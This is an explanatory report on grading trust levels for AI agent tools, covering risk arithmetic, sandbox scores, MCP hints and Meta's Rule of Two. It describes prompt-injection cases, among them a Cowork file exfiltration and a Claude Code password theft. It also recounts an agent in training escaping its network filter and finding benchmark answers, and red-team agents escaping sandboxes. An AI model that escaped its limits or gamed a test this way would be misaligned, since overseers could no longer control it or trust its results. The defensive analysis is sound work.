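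- *APPA* (2026) lets a program assign a label to unmarked data only within a limit declared in advance.

An attacker who can influence the decision to release data does not have to defeat the labels, so an exception should name the data, the recipient and the purpose. For example, permission to send Lee the delivery date is much safer than permission to send him text based on the contract.

### Small risks over many steps

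Labels record where data came from, so if an employee enters the wrong price in a staff-only database, the price is still labelled trusted. Such errors matter more as an agent takes more steps, and amplification often works by adding steps, copies and helpers.

Suppose an agent has a probability p of accepting a corrupted result at each step, meaning one that is false or hostile, and that the steps are independent. Over n steps, the chance that it accepts at least one is

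1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A tool that seems very reliable in a short task can therefore be a poor choice for a long one. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the agent would have to accept a corrupted result no more than about once in 100,000 steps. To test for that rate, a tester would need about 300,000 results without an error, by the rule of thumb for clean samples.

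The formula gives the chance that an error gets in, which may be higher than the chance of a wrong final answer, because the agent may never use the corrupted result or a later step may expose it. Where possible, the operator should pass intermediate results through a checkable tool. If this check catches 90% of corrupted results, the risk over 1,000 steps falls from 63% to 9.5%.

### Votes that share a source

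Another common precaution is to run several copies of an agent and take the majority answer. Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

Voting reduces the error rate by a factor of nearly 12. But suppose all five copies read the same stored page, which is wrong 10% of the time. Whenever the page is wrong, all five give the same wrong answer, so the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

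Real cases will often lie between these extremes. If a shared page causes 2 percentage points of each copy's 10% error rate and the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.5% of the time. Adding more copies can't bring this below 2%.

Frozen snapshots and curated corpora make shared errors more likely. Copies of one model that send similar queries to the same index will get mostly the same documents, so an attacker who plants a few texts in the collection can mislead all of them. The copies may also misread a good page in the same way.

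An operator should therefore count independent sources as well as votes. If five answers come from one page, they are one piece of evidence. CaMeL's record of where each value came from could help a program detect this. Giving the copies different collections also helps, unless those collections took the claim from the same source.

### Errors carried into training

Shared errors are particularly harmful when developers train a new model on an agent's answers, as in iterated distillation and amplification. Developers usually filter the answers first. Li and colleagues, for example, trained OpenResearcher on searches that had ended in a known correct answer. When nobody knows the correct answer, developers may rely on agreement between copies of the agent, which doesn't filter out shared errors.

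With the mixed error rates above, the majority answer is wrong on about 247 of 10,000 questions, and 200 of those errors come from shared pages. A cautious developer might keep only the questions on which all five copies agree. That removes practically all the independent errors, but it also discards about 3,400 questions, nearly all of which had a correct majority answer. The 200 shared errors remain because the copies agreed on them, so the error rate rises from 2.5% of all answers to 3.0% of those kept.

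After training, the new model may repeat a false answer without searching, so deleting the bad page from the collection no longer fixes the problem. If developers use copies of the new model in the next round of amplification, all the copies may make the same mistake even when they search different collections.

Training also removes the labels. Under the combination rule, a model trained on untrusted pages should count as untrusted. But that would apply to every model trained on web text, and FIDES assumes the planner's model is trusted. Training on an agent's answers therefore amounts to endorsing every page used to produce them, usually without anyone having reviewed those pages.

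Developers can trace each training example to its sources by storing with it the hashes of the pages the agent read and the log of the agent's calls. If a page is later found to be bad, developers can find and remove every example that used it, then retrain the model.

Searching the training data for the false sentence would find fewer of them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, stresses that a text can cause harm through its influence as well as its content. For instance, a bad page might lead an agent to stop searching, even if none of the page's wording appears in the answer. To test for this, an investigator can replay the run several times with the page and several times without it, and compare the answers.

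## Two levels of trust, several levels, or a profile

After describing each tool, an operator has to decide what the agent may do with it. The operator can sort tools into two groups, trusted and untrusted, or add one or more levels between them. Alternatively, the operator can keep the separate answers in each tool's profile and write rules about particular dangers without ranking the tools.

### The case for two levels

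With two levels of trust, the agent can freely use closed tools, which let in nothing written by outsiders and let nothing out. To use any other tool, it needs a person's approval or a machine with nothing worth stealing on it. An auditor can check this boundary, because a single outside page that reaches the agent through a closed tool proves it has failed. With five levels, the auditor also has to decide whether a tool belongs at level three or four, and careful auditors may disagree.

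Middle grades can also make a setup seem safer than it is. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scheme for scoring sandboxes, describes the most common setup as a strong virtual machine with an open network and passwords the agent can read. georgebuilds calls this a false sense of security. The virtual machine protects the computer, but the agent can still send the passwords to anyone.

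Middle levels often depend on newly written software too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outsiders reported in Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. A hostile file in the user's folder could give the agent an attacker's key to that service and have it upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The well-tested isolation software worked, but the proxy Anthropic had built to enforce the allowlist let the files through.

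Two levels still require judgement, because someone has to decide which tools count as closed. If a staff-only database counts, the trusted group contains a tool whose answers nobody can verify. If it doesn't, the agent needs approval to look up an order, and people soon approve such requests without reading them.

### The case for several levels

A two-level scheme treats a frozen snapshot and a live browser alike. An operator must therefore either block both, losing the snapshot, which is useful and can't send data anywhere, or allow both, including the browser, which can. Anthropic similarly observes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live records.

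Cowork offers three ways to share a folder: read only, read and write without deleting, and full access. Each step adds permissions without removing any, so the order is clear. Several levels work well when permissions nest like this. Snapshots, databases and allowlisted services don't nest, so ranking them requires estimating how much harm each is likely to cause.

### What a middle level is worth

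Suppose an agent's work is worth 40 per task with closed tools, 80 with a frozen snapshot and 100 with live access. The chance of a breach on each task is 0, 0.1% and 1% respectively. For each tool,

expected value = value of the work − chance of a breach × cost of a breach

| Cost of a breach | Closed tools | Snapshot | Live access | Snapshot if its true chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 79 | 90 | 70 |
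| 6,000 | 40 | 74 | 40 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 60 | −100 | −120 |
| 50,000 | 40 | 30 | −400 | −420 |

If C is the cost of a breach, the snapshot is worth more than live access when 80 − 0.001C > 100 − 0.01C, so when C is above about 2,222. It is worth more than closed tools when 80 − 0.001C > 40, so when C is below 40,000. An operator with only two levels would switch from live access to closed tools at C = 6,000. The snapshot adds the most at that point, where it is worth 74 and each alternative is worth 40.

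These benefits disappear if the operator has underestimated the risk. At a breach cost of 20,000, the operator expects 60 from the snapshot. If the true chance of a breach is 1%, the snapshot's expected value is −120, compared with 40 from closed tools. The snapshot is then also worse than live access, which carries the same risk but lets the agent do more useful work.

The operator can calculate how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose the true chance of a breach is either 0.1% or 1%. If a breach costs 20,000, the snapshot is worth choosing only when the probability that the 1% figure is correct is below about 11%. If a breach costs 6,000, that limit rises to 63%. A middle level is therefore worthwhile only if its risk estimate is good, and the estimate has to be much better when a breach is expensive.

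The chance of a breach is hard to estimate. If a breach causes a loss of 20,000, the snapshot breaks even with closed tools when that chance is 0.2%. By the usual rule of thumb, a tester would need 1,500 tests without a breach to be 95% confident that the chance is lower, and the tests cover only attacks that somebody thought of. The chance also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a test that Anthropic cites, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt.

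The zero chance of a breach for closed tools is also an estimate. If the true chance is 0.1%, closed tools are worth 20 rather than 40 at a breach cost of 20,000. A simple boundary gives the operator fewer assumptions to get wrong.

### The case for a profile

Grading a tool by a single breach probability also leaves out the kind of breach. Suppose a snapshot has a 0.1% chance per task of giving a harmful false answer and never leaks data, while an allowlisted weather service has a 0.1% chance per task of leaking data and never gives a harmful answer. They would get the same grade even though they suit different agents.

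| Agent | Cost of a leak | Cost of a false answer | Expected loss with the snapshot | Expected loss with the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll assistant | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Public safety assistant with no private data | 0 | 20,000 | 20 | 0 |

No ranking of the two tools is right for both agents. With a profile, the operator can instead write a rule such as "no tool that sends requests outside while payroll data is in use". Denning's lattice uses the same idea, since its labels don't all have to fit into a single order.

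The drawback is complexity. Even if every answer is yes or no, four questions give 16 possible profiles, and an operator with ten tools has 40 answers to keep up to date. Few users could make sense of that in the middle of a task. Somebody also has to write rules that determine what the agent may do given a tool's profile.

### How well people grade risks

Engineers and managers have long graded risks with a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings of how often something happens and how bad it is. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. In the decision example, a "medium" level covering breach chances from 0.01% to 1%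 would include both a snapshot worth 78 and one worth −120 at a breach cost of 20,000.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company rates a yearly risk as low if its chance is below 50% and its cost is below £50,000, and as medium if one of them is above its limit. The company then compares two risks:

- a 60% chance of losing £15,000, rated medium, with an expected loss of £9,000;
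- a 40% chance of losing £35,000, rated low, with an expected loss of £14,000.

Cox showed that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can produce worse decisions than choosing at random. Agent tools may well fit this pattern, because a wrong detail from a web page is common and usually does little harm, while the theft of a whole database is rare and very damaging.

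People also avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites risk consultant Douglas Hubbard's analysis, in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. Five levels used this way separate risks little better than two. A review in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, lists this bias toward the middle among the known faults of matrices, along with range compression. The reviewers easily found 30 papers that still recommended matrices as best practice.

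Risk matrices are popular partly because people think they are the best method when there is little or no data, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). Operators of agent tools often lack data, and a rough grade may be all they can produce. Cox himself recommends using the matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating, rather than banning them.

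His findings support recording the chance and severity of a harm where someone can estimate them, and keeping different kinds of harm separate. They are not a reason to prefer two levels to five, because a two-level scheme compresses the range even more.

### Britain's cut from six levels to three

In April 2014, the British government reduced its secrecy levels from six to three. Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret became Official, Secret and Top Secret. The 2013 press release, *Radical overhaul for Whitehall security*, said that staff tended to mark documents too high, sometimes to avoid responsibility, and that three clear levels would leave less room for error. More than 700,000 civil servants and military personnel had to learn the new system.

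According to the trade association ADS's *New government security classification scheme goes live* (2014), the Official level replaced every level from Unclassified to Confidential. The government expected Official to cover about 90% of its business. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, asked whether documents from the old middle levels would move up to Secret instead, because Britain's treaties with NATO and the EU still used those levels. Removing a middle level can therefore make people either more or less restrictive.

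Finer grades remained inside the broad level. Officials could mark a document Official-Sensitive from the start, and the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) now allows at least four versions of Official:

- Official, for public release;
- Official;
- Official-Sensitive;
- Official-Sensitive, recipients only.

The harm from a leak at this level ranges from none to, in exceptional cases, a threat to someone's life, which is a good example of range compression. The main level sets the basic protection, and the extra markings help cope with this range by giving instructions on sharing and handling.

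The announcements included no error rates for the old system, so the reform is evidence of what officials found confusing but doesn't prove that three levels work better. It does suggest that an organisation can have everyone learn a few levels and add details for the people who need them. An operator could do the same with agent tools by showing users two or three modes and keeping the full profiles for whoever sets the rules.

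### Yes-or-no hints from the tool's maker

The Model Context Protocol, the standard that many connectors use, has had a small profile of its own since March 2025, made up of four yes-or-no hints that a server (the program that supplies an agent with tools) can attach to each tool. The default answers are the worst-case ones (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026).

| Hint | Question | Answer if the hint is missing |
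|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something as well as add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | Yes |

Even honest developers can answer the last question differently. Outreach, a sales software company, marks all its tools as open-world in *Tool Annotations* because they contact its own servers. The documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, has example tools for creating, updating and deleting records, and all three are marked as not open-world. Both readings are reasonable, since "outside" can mean outside the program or outside the company. But a user who blocks open-world tools would lose all of Outreach's tools and could keep a tool that deletes records.

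A dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol, asked during the original review how a program could use information that it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint. The protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of its official software kit, warns that programs should never decide how to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server.

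That makes the hints most useful where an operator already trusts the server, such as one run by its own company. A program can then skip confirmation for reading but ask for it before deleting. The maintainers want programs to give more weight to hints from trusted servers than to hints from unknown ones, but they report that most programs still treat installing a server as the only sign of trust. Most programs therefore have only two levels of trust, installed and not installed, though more are possible.

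The hints also leave out two parts of the lethal trifecta, access to private data and a way to send data out. Staff at OpenAI and GitHub found these gaps in their own products and jointly proposed hints about trust and sensitivity. By mid-2026, the Model Context Protocol group reviewing the hints had six proposals to consider. The proposed hints could help a program detect when a session has all three parts of the trifecta. But the maintainers advise using a sandbox or network rule to enforce any restriction that must hold, such as a ban on sending data.

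### OpenAI's warning label

OpenAI uses a two-level scheme for some features. Since February 2026, it has put an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label means the industry hasn't yet fully dealt with the feature's risks, most often prompt injection. Users decide whether to accept those risks, and OpenAI's standard warranties don't cover these features.

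A single label is easy to recognise and usually links to an explanation of the particular risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. In OpenAI's published screenshot of Codex's settings, one warning about internet access appears beside the controls for allowed sites and request methods. The same warning seems to apply whether a user lets the agent read one manual or opens the whole web, so someone who has carefully narrowed the settings gets no sign of having reduced the danger.

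The label also leaves the decision to the person least able to estimate the chance of an attack. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced the same day, protects sensitive work better because it removes the risky functions instead of labeling them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts with a profile and ends with a choice between two outcomes. It asks whether an agent, within one session, can

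- process untrustworthy inputs (A);
- reach sensitive systems or private data (B);
- change something or communicate externally (C).

An agent may work on its own with up to two of these. With all three, it needs supervision, such as a person's approval for certain actions. Three yes-or-no answers make eight combinations, and the rule allows seven of them without supervision.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer can let it read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or test it on a mailbox with no private data, which removes B. The developer can also let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft, which limits C. The best choice depends on the work, and the rule lets the developer choose in a way that a single ranking of tools would not.

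An agent's access can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first researches on the open web without private data, then loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The connection must stay off after that, because the agent may already have read an injected instruction on the web and could otherwise send out what it found in those systems.

An agent with only A and C satisfies the rule but can still do harm without any private data, as in the AI Security Institute's July incident on GitHub. Yet the diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) marks the overlap of any two properties as "Safe". Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false answers, and calls it a supplement to other precautions.

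The rule differs from the four questions in a tool profile in that it adds private data, combines sending data out with changing things, and leaves out whether anyone can check the result. The rule is enough to block the worst data thefts, but not to choose between a snapshot and a curated corpus, which differ mainly in how reliable their answers are.

### Scores for sandboxes

The sandbox taxonomy keeps much more detail. It scores seven layers of protection, including the network, files, credentials and logging. Each gets a strength from 0 to 4, which TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the head of the software company Coder, explains as follows:

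- 0: no protection;
- 1: a restriction that the agent's program can ignore;
- 2: a restriction in software that the agent can't bypass from inside, but an operator could change;
- 3: a restriction in the core of the operating system that nobody can undo once it is on;
- 4: the dangerous resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

The taxonomy keeps a product's scores separate and counts data theft as dealt with only if the product scores at least 2 for each of files, the network and credentials. The table applies that rule to four of the 26 products scored.

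| Product | Files | Network | Credentials | Average of the three | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | No |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 | No |
| Leash | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | No |
| nono | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | Yes |

If the rule used the average instead, E2B and Claude Code would pass with 2.3, although an agent in either can read the user's keys. Averaging also treats a 4 as twice as strong as a 2, which nobody has shown. Requiring a minimum score on every relevant layer is a sounder test because strong protection for files doesn't make up for exposed passwords.

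The scores are less certain than the scale. According to TechRadar, nearly all of them come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests. They can also go out of date or reflect only one setup. For example, Claude Code's score of 1 for credentials does not reflect its option to keep keys in a proxy.

georgebuilds scores a combination of products by taking the higher score on each layer. E2B and Warden together therefore score 2 for credentials and pass the test for data theft. This assumes that neither product interferes with the other. That needs checking, because a sandbox can stop agents from starting, as GitLab's did in June.

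### The September 2026 pause

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI found that it had misjudged an intermediate level of trust. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. When the search tool returned nothing relevant, the agent tried to reach outside search engines with its own code. It eventually found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. It had also found the BrowseComp questions in the stored copy and searched them for the answer.

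OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The operator in the decision example makes the same mistake by believing the snapshot's chance of a breach is 0.1% when it is much higher. The failure happened because the agent could run code that could reach the internet, not because of the stored pages, so even an accurate profile of the search tool wouldn't have shown the problem. An operator has to estimate the risk for the agent's whole environment.

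OpenAI stopped the training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, without first ranking the tools by risk. This was reasonable because the filter's failure cast doubt on its other estimates too. An operator who uses several trust levels should likewise have a closed mode ready in case one of the estimates fails.

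The pause was expensive but lasted only 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. OpenAI also says it found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

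The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

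### Should grades fall as models become more capable?

One argument for relaxing grades as models improve is that newer models resist injected instructions better. OpenAI plans to remove the Elevated Risk label from features once safeguards are good enough. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Its developers now routinely give Claude such access and get more done.

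But a breach can also do more damage when a model has more skill and more access. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stricter safeguards after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its model Astra might reach OpenAI's highest level of hacking ability.

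In the decision example, these changes can offset each other. Suppose a better model halves the snapshot's breach chance to 0.05%, but the loss from a breach rises from 20,000 to 60,000. The expected loss per task grows from 20 to 30, and the snapshot's value falls from 60 to 50, still above the 40 from closed tools. If the loss from a breach rises to 100,000, the snapshot's value falls to 30 and closed tools are better, unless the new model also does more valuable work with the snapshot.

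Resistance to injection doesn't stop every attack, either. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included steps to read the user's cloud passwords and send them out. Claude followed those steps in 24 of 25 runs. Because the prompt came from the user, there was little to mark it as an attack. Limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the theft.

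A model's capability affects some answers in a tool profile more than others. Who wrote a snapshot's pages doesn't depend on which model reads them. But the answers about sending data out and changing things cover only known routes, and a more capable agent may find others. Nakano and colleagues, for example, considered WebGPT's web access safe partly because the model seemed too weak to get round its limits. An operator should treat those two answers as expired whenever the model changes, and repeat the tests before giving the new model the same access.

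Of a tool's properties, the checkability of its results depends least on which model is using it. A more capable model may be more likely to find a bug in a proof checker, but a second checker can still test the same proof. Tools with checkable results are therefore the safest starting point for a new model whose other risks nobody has measured yet.
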